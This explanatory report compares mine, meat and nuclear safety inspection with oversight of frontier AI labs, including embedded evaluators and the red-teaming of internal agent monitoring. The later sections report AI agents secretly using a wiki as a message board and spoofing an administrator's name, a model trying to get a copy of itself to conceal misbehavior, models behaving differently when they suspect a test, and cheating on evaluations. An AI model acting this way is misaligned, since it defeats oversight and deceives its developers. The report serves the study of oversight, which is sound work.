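On April 5, 2010, methane ignited at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia, causing a small explosion that set off a much larger explosion of coal dust. Twenty-nine miners died, the most in any US coal mine disaster in nearly 40 years. A subsidiary of Massey Energy owned the mine.

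Inspectors had already used their powers heavily at Upper Big Branch. In its internal review, MSHA (2012) counted 684 violations that inspectors had cited in the 18 months before the explosion, including 56 they had judged to be unwarrantable failures. In fiscal 2009 the mine received more citations and orders for unwarrantable failure than any other in the country.

But a withdrawal order of this kind covers only the area that the violation affects and ends when the violation is fixed, so the company could fix one problem at a time and keep mining. A notice that the mine had a pattern of violations would have threatened production much more, but a computer error at MSHA's headquarters once kept Upper Big Branch off the list of mines to consider for one. The local district also lacked the staff to carry out six warranted investigations into whether the mine's managers had knowingly broken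 the rules.

The company also made it harder for inspectors to see violations. Despite the ban on advance notice, it warned its foremen that inspectors were coming, and the foremen corrected violations while the inspectors traveled underground. Inspectors can stop work on the spot only if the danger is still there when they arrive. The company also recorded hazards in internal production reports instead of the official examination books, and it intimidated miners into not reporting problems to MSHA.

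Inspectors also missed dangers that the company had not hidden. Mines spread crushed rock over coal dust to stop it from exploding. Inspectors at Upper Big Branch followed an outdated procedure for sampling the dust, so they did not test some newly mined areas. MSHA told them to judge the dust in older areas by eye, although studies had shown this to be unreliable. They did not recognize accumulations of coal dust in passages near the active coal face. They also inspected one of these passages four times without noticing that the company had not installed the extra roof supports it had promised.

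In the four months before the explosion, even the official examination books contained hundreds of entries showing how long hazards had gone uncorrected, but inspectors did not review them effectively.

MSHA had lost many experienced inspectors to budget cuts. All but one of the lead inspectors on the mine's regular inspections had joined after 2006, and their time at the agency ranged from 13 to 52 months. In 2004 the agency's technical staff had investigated a flood of methane through cracks in the mine's floor and suggested ways to deal with another one, but nobody added the suggestions to the mine's ventilation plan. By 2009 the officials who remembered the incident had changed jobs, and the reports weren't in the files that their successors used.

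The district's ventilation supervisor did see that ventilation was a problem. On March 9, 2010, he began an inspection of three parts of the mine at the same time. A week later he told Massey's corporate managers about problems that the mine's own managers were not fixing. The explosion came on April 5, 27 days after that inspection began. An MSHA inspector was in the mine that day, about four miles from where the explosion started, and left before it happened.

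The internal review found no evidence that the district's actions had caused the explosion. But according to NPR's *Mine Safety Agency Could Have Prevented Deadly Disaster* (2012), an independent panel concluded that timely enforcement would have made the explosion less likely and might have prevented it. The World Socialist Web Site (2012) quoted a passage arguing that, with such enforcement, even a gas explosion would have lacked the fuel to set off a massive dust explosion. The review's and the panel's conclusions are compatible, since the company created the hazard and MSHA failed to stop it. But the panel's conclusion is more useful for judging inspectors, because their job is to stop companies that ignore the rules.

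After the disaster, MSHA began surprise "impact inspections" at mines with bad records. Inspectors arrived in unmarked vehicles in the late afternoon or evening. Between April and August 2010 they issued about 200 withdrawal orders at 111 mines, according to Safety+Health's *MSHA crackdown yields thousands of citations*. MSHA chose these mines because it expected to find problems, so the figures don't show how much the surprise added.

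### Meat plants and other workplaces

Meat inspectors have similar powers over a smaller area. They can stop a slaughter line, tag a machine to forbid the plant to use it, or hold back particular meat. They can do this if conditions are dirty, meat is contaminated, animals are handled cruelly, or they can't tell whether the meat is safe. The plant can appeal to the inspector's supervisor, but the line stays stopped in the meantime unless someone in the agency lifts the action. The district office usually decides whether to suspend inspection at an entire plant.

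Inspectors can also withhold the mark of inspection, without which the plant cannot legally sell the meat. This gives them an advantage over mine inspectors, because a mine keeps running until an inspector orders people out. A slaughterhouse can't gain by keeping inspectors away, and it has little reason to ignore an instruction to stop, because it couldn't sell the meat it went on to produce.

OSHA's workplace safety inspectors have much less power. If they find an imminent danger, they must tell the employer and the workers, and they can recommend that the Labor Department ask a federal court for an injunction. The employer may stop voluntarily, but only a judge can order it to. For less urgent hazards, the employer doesn't have to fix anything until OSHA issues a citation. An audit found that OSHA issued citations an average of 81 days after the inspection, according to Safety+Health's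 *OIG report*, although employers fixed about a third of the problems within 24 hours.

| Inspector | What the inspector can stop alone | Who else can order a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Meat inspector | A line, a machine or a batch of meat | The district office, for the entire plant |
| Mine inspector | Work in the dangerous or affected area | A court, if the company disobeys |
| Nuclear resident | Nothing | Senior NRC officials |
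| OSHA inspector | Nothing | A federal judge |

A resident inspector at a nuclear plant has no more personal power than an OSHA inspector, but the NRC, unlike OSHA, can order a shutdown without going to court. The resident rarely needs such an order, because the plant's license sets limits that require a shutdown. A mistaken order can take a large source of electricity off the grid, and would cost much more than an hour's lost work in one part of a mine.

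### When one person can hold this power

Personal authority works best if one trained person can see the danger. Hrica, Eiter and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Fall-Related Imminent Danger Orders in the Metal/Nonmetal Mining Sector*, studied orders from 2010 to 2017 at non-coal mines. Most of the orders concerned falls. In 84% of those cases, workers had no fall protection, weren't using it or were using it wrongly. One basic step, such as clipping on a harness, would usually have made the job safe. An inspector can see that a man on top of a truck has no harness without consulting a laboratory or committee. Coal dust at Upper Big Branch was much harder to judge by eye, and the inspectors failed to stop it.

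The stop also has to do little enough harm that an occasional mistake is tolerable. Mine orders usually meet this condition because they cover a limited area and end once the company fixes the problem. Congress also protected workers from losing pay. If an inspector sends a miner out for lack of training, the company must keep paying the miner and can't dismiss him for it. Miners who lose work because an order closes a mine can claim up to a week's pay, as the FMSHRC explains. Without these rules, miners would have a reason to hide problems from inspectors.

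Quick review matters more as the stop gets longer. Waiting three years for a hearing does a company little harm if the order lasted an hour, but when an accident order closes an entire mine for weeks, the company doesn't get the lost production back even if it eventually wins its case. The Mine Act therefore speeds up cases about imminent danger, but the commission's backlog suggests that companies can't count on a fast answer in other cases.

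Finally, inspectors need protection from pressure, both from the company and from their own agency. The Mine Act helps by requiring an inspector who finds an imminent danger to issue an order, so a mine manager can't reasonably ask for a favor. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had no such rule. MSHA's own managers can still cancel a citation or order, however, and in more than 20% of the cancellations in the 2021 audit, the stated reason was vague or missing. Some of those inspectors may have made mistakes, but the records often don't show whether the agency had a good reason to overrule them.

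### Pausing a training run

A developer could restart a paused training run from its last checkpoint, so the direct cost would be the idle equipment. If a run used 100,000 chips that each cost $2 an hour, a one-day pause would cost:

100,000 × $2 × 24 = $4.8 million

These numbers are illustrative, and the developer might care more about losing time to its competitors. A large company could probably withstand a mistaken pause of a day or two, but not one of several months.

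A mine inspector can close one passage and let miners continue elsewhere. An inspector at an AI lab could not stop just the dangerous part of a training run, because all the chips work on the same model, although the company's other projects could continue.

Pausing a training run would also protect people less directly than a withdrawal order, which moves miners out of danger even if the methane is still there. A pause keeps the model from becoming more capable, but an earlier checkpoint might already be running as an agent inside the company. In the Hugging Face break-in, cutting off the models' internet access would have been more useful than stopping a training run. An inspector would need the power to cut off a model's internet access as well as to pause its training.

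Recognizing danger would be the hardest part of an inspector's job at an AI lab. A mine inspector can spot a missing harness, but one person looking at test results halfway through training would often be unsure whether the model was safe. The imminent danger standard would also fit badly, because under the mining commission's reasoning, a model that might help someone build a weapon after its release next year would be a serious hazard but not an imminent one.

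The orders for missed deadlines and untrained miners would be easier to adapt. An inspector could check the developer's records to see whether it had run a required safety test before continuing past an agreed point in training, or had fixed a monitoring system by the date it promised. If not, the inspector could pause the run until the developer did so. The inspector would only have to decide whether the developer had done what the rules required, not whether the model was dangerous. These checks would still miss dangers that nobody had thought to write a rule about.

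Frontier AI also has no equivalent of the mine safety commission to review a pause. MSHA oversees more than 12,000 mines, so inspectors and judges get a lot of practice. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so a new commission would see few cases and could take many years to settle what counts as a good reason to stop. One way to limit the harm from mistakes would be to let an inspector's pause expire after a few days unless senior officials renewed it.

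An inspector at an AI company would probably face much more pressure than a mine inspector. A pause at a leading AI company could become national news and move its share price within hours, and the inspector would know that before signing the order. A rule that the inspector "shall" pause a run would help if the trigger were a missing test. It would help much less if the inspector first had to judge that the model was dangerous, because the company and the inspector's superiors could argue that the evidence was not yet strong enough.

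## What outside evaluators inside AI companies were allowed to see in 2026

In 2026 some AI companies began to admit embedded evaluators. These evaluators belong to outside organizations, usually private ones, and work inside a company with access to some of its internal systems and staff. They do part of a resident inspector's job, but they are not government employees and have no right of entry, no duty to report to the state and no power to stop anything. They enter by agreement with the company, and that agreement determines what they can see and publish.

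Before that, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why this isn't enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is still using a model internally. Many risks also depend on the company's precautions, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may behave differently if it recognizes a test. Apollo markets itself as an evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during internal testing, supports it.

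### The first engagements

In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic red-teaming part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents, which means attacking it to find weaknesses. Such systems look for signs that an agent is doing something harmful and flag them for people to review. METR reported that the employee found several new weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues call this work the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems.

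After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, staff from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the models had behaved. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The small team also had too much material to read, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Like the FDA inspectors who saw only printouts at Able Laboratories, investigators who can't reach the original data may miss something important, even if the company is honest with them.

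One METR employee and one Redwood employee also tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents from July 21 to August 11. They had good access this time. They could read OpenAI's internal code, the monitor's instructions and settings, and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). They mainly wanted to know how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored, and whether an agent could in principle disable or subvert the monitoring.

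METR and Redwood Research found new vulnerabilities and wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI's researchers and security staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), OpenAI has told METR that it has since patched all the ones that affect its production safeguards, but METR has not checked. METR could only report what OpenAI said, whereas a mine inspector can go back and check a repair. OpenAI was expanding the monitoring system during the exercise, so the findings describe the system as of July 21 and don't show how well it works now.

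The two monitoring exercises took nine person-weeks in total, and both revealed new weaknesses. This is good evidence that outsiders who can read the code and question the staff find problems quickly. It is weaker evidence of how dangerous the problems were, or of which ones the company would soon have found itself.

### What Amodei and Altman promised

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring an outside evaluation team into the company's offices. An Anthropic researcher had resigned that week and warned that AI could cause human extinction, which led to calls for the government to step in (Ough, 2026, *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*). The evaluators would get desks, badges and access to the company's training and safety procedures. They could publish their main findings without Anthropic's editorial control and report what access they had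 not received.

Amodei wanted every frontier developer to do the same. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes his call for "ongoing, employee-like access". He wanted evaluators to report incidents, verify that companies kept their safety commitments, and help assess both the finished models and how companies train them.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise the same day that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The phrase is vague, because employees of a large company differ in what they can see. Ough also had reason to doubt that the promises would last, because OpenAI had announced a "Superalignment" safety unit in 2023 and dissolved it within a year.

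### METR's six evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic stated its promise more precisely on October 15. It gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, and let them use internal tools about as freely as its own risk assessment team can, according to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. This access is close to the standard that Charnock and colleagues recommend.

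Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive information (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of what evaluators need to see could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The company therefore wants evaluators to examine this material and publicly report their conclusions.

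These terms were better than METR's previous ones. For a review published on October 20, Anthropic could veto publication, and the reviewers worked only from the company's internal risk report, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic did not redact anything or change any of the reviewers' conclusions.

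Anthropic redacted much of the next major report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was published on November 5 and examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

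Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since a detailed account of how a leading company speeds up its research would be valuable to competitors. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure which was right. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they can't see it. Drug inspectors also keep trade secrets confidential, but they can show the evidence to colleagues at the FDA, which has the power to act on it. METR has no such agency to report to, so lawmakers and the public have to take its judgment largely on trust.

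METR used its access to disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July 15 models was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the threshold meant to give early warning of danger from automated research. METR would probably have left that out if it had only wanted to please the company.

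The disagreement became public 113 days after July 15. Anthropic may have heard METR's view earlier, but anyone outside the company who wanted to respond had to wait almost four months. Even so, NPR reports that the assessment's account of AI significantly speeding up Anthropic's work worried people in the field and prompted calls for new regulation.

Anthropic has two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It is also in early discussions with several organizations, including Hugging Face.

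### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI set out plans on September 22 for outsiders to assess its safety cases, structured arguments that the company is managing an activity's risks adequately. The assessments would cover training, testing, internal deployment and release, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Assessors would also ask whether OpenAI's training methods rewarded deception. Companies would get time to fix problems before an assessor published them, and could request redactions.

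On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations:

| Assessor | What it will study | People and time |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Not announced |
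| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar problems | A team approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Interpretability researchers |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results. Misaligned behavior is behavior the developer did not intend. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire is an interpretability company. OpenAI and METR have reached a preliminary agreement to test the monitoring system again.

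Transluce has published the terms of its access in the most detail. From early December, its staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They will be able to read the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. They will also see some of OpenAI's alignment tests, its safety case documents and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this arrangement is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

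OpenAI can also ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. If Transluce found that an internal model was deceptive, the public might not hear about it, even while OpenAI's staff were using the model every day. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which sits above the company's managers, will receive the complete findings. Transluce can also bring that committee any disputes about its access.

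Apollo's terms are stricter about conversations. OpenAI approves in advance which employees the evaluators can talk to. If anyone else approaches them, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

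Requiring attestation is partly justified, because one engineer's casual remark may be wrong. The rule about unapproved employees does more harm. Unlike the employee who reported Able Laboratories to the FDA, or a miner who requests an inspection, an OpenAI employee could not properly discuss a concern with Apollo without OpenAI knowing. OpenAI's protocols also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

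### The dispute over OpenAI's terms

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees. She argued that talking to employees helps evaluators notice what they have missed. Leicht had worried that government officials would stop employees from talking in a company's Slack channel, but at OpenAI, not even the private evaluators could read internal Slack messages.

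The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organizations and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to run the pilots, but he thought they fell short of Altman's promise. He noticed that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that companies had signed in September, and did not mention Altman's promise.

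OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and can ask OpenAI for statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

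Companies have reasonable grounds for caution. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached sensitive information. A company that has never hosted evaluators may want to start with a limited trial. But security can't explain all of the restrictions. Evaluators working on OpenAI's own equipment in OpenAI's offices could read Slack without taking anything away, and Anthropic, which has similar secrets to protect, lets METR use nearly the same tools as its own risk assessors.

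The argument sharpened in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

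OpenAI's announcement tends to support Apollo. In it, OpenAI promised access in the first stage to "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints", along with training data, monitoring systems and flagged behavior. OpenAI also listed four claims for Apollo to assess, including that models had not attempted subversion during internal use. Apollo could hardly assess that claim with access to only part of one model's training. However, the word "selected" does let OpenAI limit which models and checkpoints it shares, and it might provide more access later in the four months.

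The public knows about the disagreement because Apollo Research had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency". This right makes it harder for a company to claim that the evaluators examined everything, though it doesn't give them access to any more systems.

### How independent the evaluators are

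Some AI evaluators take no money from the companies they assess, unlike Gujarat's auditors under the old system. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Donors promised METR about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI either, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

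The companies still choose their evaluators. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce has some reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Apollo criticized OpenAI a few weeks into its pilot, which suggests that this incentive doesn't always keep evaluators from speaking out.

Goodfire's work, by contrast, is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but outsiders shouldn't count it as a check on the company.

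Gyges doubts that METR is independent even of Anthropic. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Cultural capture develops under these conditions, and METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the July models is only one piece of evidence against capture. Gyges also objected that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The last point is hard to dispute, because METR's six evaluators depend on Anthropic's continued agreement, whereas the NRC's resident inspectors would keep their office at Clinton even if the plant's owner wanted them gone.

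### Google, Meta and SpaceX

Google and Meta have given outsiders considerable access of another kind. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company was about to release a model. This access lets an evaluator test a model before the public sees it, but the evaluator depends on the company's description of how its staff use and monitor the model.

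Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX, supported Amodei's plan within hours of its publication. His support did not commit SpaceX to giving evaluators any particular system access, length of stay or publication rights, and the OpenAI pilots show how important those details are.

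## What on-site staff at an AI lab could and could not see

Suppose a government inspector had the same tools METR's six evaluators use at Anthropic, and a legal right to keep using them. The inspector would learn much less from walking around the offices than a resident inspector does at a reactor, who can see rust or a leaking pipe. Most of the evidence would be in files, so the inspector would spend the day reading records, running tests on models and asking employees questions.

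### What the evidence could reveal

An AI company has to share its chips among many teams, so it keeps schedules and logs of who started each job, how many chips it used and how long it ran. An inspector could use these records to find a large training run that the company had not disclosed, or one that continued after the company had promised to stop it. The logs show how big a job was but not necessarily what it was for, so the inspector may also have to read the code or ask the team.

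Training data show what a company is trying to teach a model. A large new set of virology problems, for example, might be an early sign that the next model will know more about dangerous viruses. The reward design matters just as much. In reinforcement learning, a program or another model grades each attempt at a task. If the grader gives full marks to software that only appears to work, the model learns to write such software. An inspector who read the grader's instructions could spot this flaw before the run began. Apollo Research and OpenAI have found that, as this kind of training continues, models can increasingly favor what the grader rewards over what users ask for.

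Checkpoints let an inspector find out when a behavior first appeared. Apollo Research argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo also worries that a misaligned model could interfere with the training of its successor.

Transcripts record what an AI agent did, such as the commands it ran and the websites it visited, and often its chain of thought. They could reveal an agent cheating, getting around a restriction or hiding what it had done. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. They also made some edits from an account with an administrator's name, except that a Latin "e" was replaced with a nearly identical Cyrillic letter.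 A person reading the transcript could easily miss the substitution, although a simple program would catch it.

OpenAI apparently knew about the wiki many months before the public did. An inspector who read the company's incident reports might have learned of it much sooner, without having to find the transcripts.

An inspector can use monitoring alerts to find agents that may have done something harmful. But a month without alerts could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor wasn't working. Charnock and colleagues therefore want evaluators to check whether monitoring covers all the activity that matters, whether it reliably flags harmful behavior, and what employees do with the alerts.

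An inspector with access to internal messages could see that an engineer raised a concern and a manager dismissed it. In meetings, the inspector could hear a team decide to skip a test to meet a deadline. In private conversations, employees could share doubts that they don't want to put in writing.

A company could withhold or tidy every one of these sources:

| Evidence | Can a person read it unaided? | How a company could hide or tidy it |
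|---|---|---|
| Compute schedules and job logs | Yes, but the purpose of a job may be unclear | Label a training run as routine work, or run it on rented chips |
| Training data | Only small samples | Show a cleaned-up selection |
| Reward design | Yes, with programming experience | Show the written policy instead of the grader in use |
| Checkpoints | No, someone has to run the model | Delete early copies, or supply a different version |
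| Transcripts | Yes, but only a tiny share of them | Leave out some agents, or supply summaries |
| Monitoring alerts | Yes, unless there are too many | Make the monitor less sensitive, or close alerts without investigating |
| Internal messages | Yes, after learning the jargon | Move the conversation to private phones |
| Meetings | Yes | Settle the matter beforehand |
| Private talk | Yes, if employees are willing | Require approval for each conversation |

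Inspectors could catch some of this by comparing records, as drug inspectors do. Suppose that a company has 100,000 chips. Over 30 days they could provide:

100,000 × 24 × 30 = 72 million chip-hours

If the jobs in the log add up to only 60 million, the inspector can ask what happened to the other 12 million. Some chips were probably idle or broken, but the company should have records of that too.

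Evaluators who depend on what a company chooses to show them can't do this. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided extra nonpublic evidence in writing and in conversation. METR acknowledged that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

### How many people it would take to read everything

AI companies measure text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so a person who reads 250 words a minute gets through about 333 tokens. Assume, for illustration, that a company's monitoring system has to read 400 million tokens a minute. To keep up, the company would need this many people reading at any moment:

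400,000,000 / 333 ≈ 1.2 million

Nobody can read around the clock. There are 168 hours in a week, and a full-time employee works about 40 of them:

1.2 million × 168/40 ≈ 5 million employees

The real number could be much lower, partly because agents reread a lot of the same material as they work. But even if the company had only a thousandth as much text, reading it would take about 5,000 people working full time, while the NRC has about 150 resident inspectors for the whole country.

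Inspectors could read a random sample instead, which works well for common problems. Suppose that a company's agents complete a million tasks a day and inspectors read the transcripts of 1,000. If agents misbehave in one task in 100, the inspectors should find about ten cases. If they misbehave in one task in 10,000, the chance of finding even one is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 10%

There would still be 100 bad cases that day, and one might be serious. Inspectors could improve their chances of finding it by concentrating on agents that can use the internet or change the company's code, just as resident inspectors at reactors concentrate on the equipment that matters most. But they would miss trouble in places they thought were safe.

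### Relying on AI to read the records

Inspectors would need AI tools to read most of the transcripts and choose which ones a person should see. Suppose a tool reads all million transcripts, finds 90 of the 100 bad ones and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others. The inspectors would then have about 1,090 transcripts to read and would find 90 bad ones, whereas without the tool they would probably find none.

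Inspectors would have difficulty knowing whether the tool finds 90%. They could plant transcripts of known misbehavior and count how many the tool catches, but that only measures how well it finds the kinds of misbehavior they thought of. The ten it misses could also be the worst, if those agents were better at hiding what they did.

AI monitors are often built from the developer's own internal models, according to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026). An inspector who borrowed the company's monitor would be relying on the company being inspected, and perhaps on a model closely related to the one under suspicion. The two models might overlook the same things or even cooperate. In a 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR noted that OpenAI had reported attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior.

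A regulator could bring in a model from another developer, but the company would object to letting a competitor's model read its secrets. Running the outside model on computers that the competitor can't reach would answer most of that objection. The regulator could also use a model with published weights, although it might be less capable than the agents it was checking. The best arrangement is probably to run two unrelated tools and have people read the transcripts where they disagree, plus a random sample of those that neither tool flagged. This would cost more, and both tools could still miss the same thing.

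### When a model suspects a test

An inspector can also gather evidence by testing a model, but the model may behave differently if it recognizes the test. At Upper Big Branch, foremen who had been warned of an inspection corrected violations while the inspectors were traveling underground. A model that behaves well only during tests would create a similar problem without anyone at the company having to warn it.

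METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often seemed aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. Apollo Research and OpenAI have shown that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how models behave, though a model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would. An inspector therefore couldn't assume that good test results would carry over to ordinary work.

A model's good behavior is also hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly and that OpenAI had noticed and reported other misbehavior, because this suggested that the company would also notice something worse. METR might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. It thought ordinary pre-release tests could not check for this, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

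On-site inspectors would have that access and could read transcripts of agents doing the company's real work, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. They could also check how the company responded to earlier misbehavior. METR wants evaluators to examine whether training may be hiding evidence of a worse problem, according to its proposal for assessing loss-of-control risks. For example, if a company penalizes a model whenever its chain of thought mentions cheating, the model might stop mentioning it and keep cheating. OpenAI told METR that it avoids such training, and an inspector could verify that by reading the reward design.

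Inspectors would depend heavily on models' chain of thought remaining readable. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists this readability among the things a developer must be able to show before it can safely continue. If models stopped reasoning in plain language, transcripts would still show what an agent did, but much less about why.

### Whole-Lab Inspection

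Some people think human inspectors could see nearly everything that matters. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a 2026 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, proposes Whole-Lab Inspection, under which the United States and China would send inspectors into each other's leading AI companies to verify an agreement to slow down. The inspectors could enter the buildings, question employees, and read messages, work logs, code and records of computing use, but could not change anything. AI agents would help them search the files.

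According to the proposal, most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes and save logs of their experiments, so inspectors would only need permission to read these records. Inspectors would start with the jobs that use the most computing power and check whether they were for forbidden research. To find hidden projects, governments would compare chip makers' sales records with the computing power companies had declared, and look at satellite images and electricity use.

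Inspectors could probably verify that a company was obeying limits on things they can count. For example, they could check that it was not running a training job above a certain size, that its agents stopped after the permitted number of hours, or that a data center was only running finished models. A large training run needs thousands of chips for weeks, and many employees would know about it.

The commentary also claims that inspectors could enforce much finer limits, including on how far post-training improves a model and which abilities it targets. Its argument for this is weaker. It compares the task to American and Russian inspectors counting each other's nuclear warheads, but those inspectors agree on what a warhead is. Inspectors at an AI lab might not agree on whether a set of programming problems was meant to make a model safer or better at AI research, and the same set could do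 both.

Measuring a model's improvement can be just as difficult. METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of a software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on what METR did with those attempts:

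| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these estimates reliable. If a treaty had limited models to a time horizon of 50 hours, American and Chinese inspectors could have reached opposite conclusions from the same data.

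The Brookings Institution's *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the objection in its title. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) supports it, pointing out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish their models' scores on alignment tests, but it's hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra worries that people are talking about verifying and auditing safety before companies have made claims that anyone could check.

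Even good access can produce weak evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of how employees used its models. In its review, METR (2026) concluded that the survey revealed little about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing. Earlier METR research had also found that people have trouble answering such surveys accurately.

Anthropic hopes to help evaluators understand a company's systems as well as the company does. That would be a big improvement on testing finished models from outside. But an inspector who knew as much as Anthropic's researchers could still be unsure what the evidence meant, as those researchers were in METR's October assessment.

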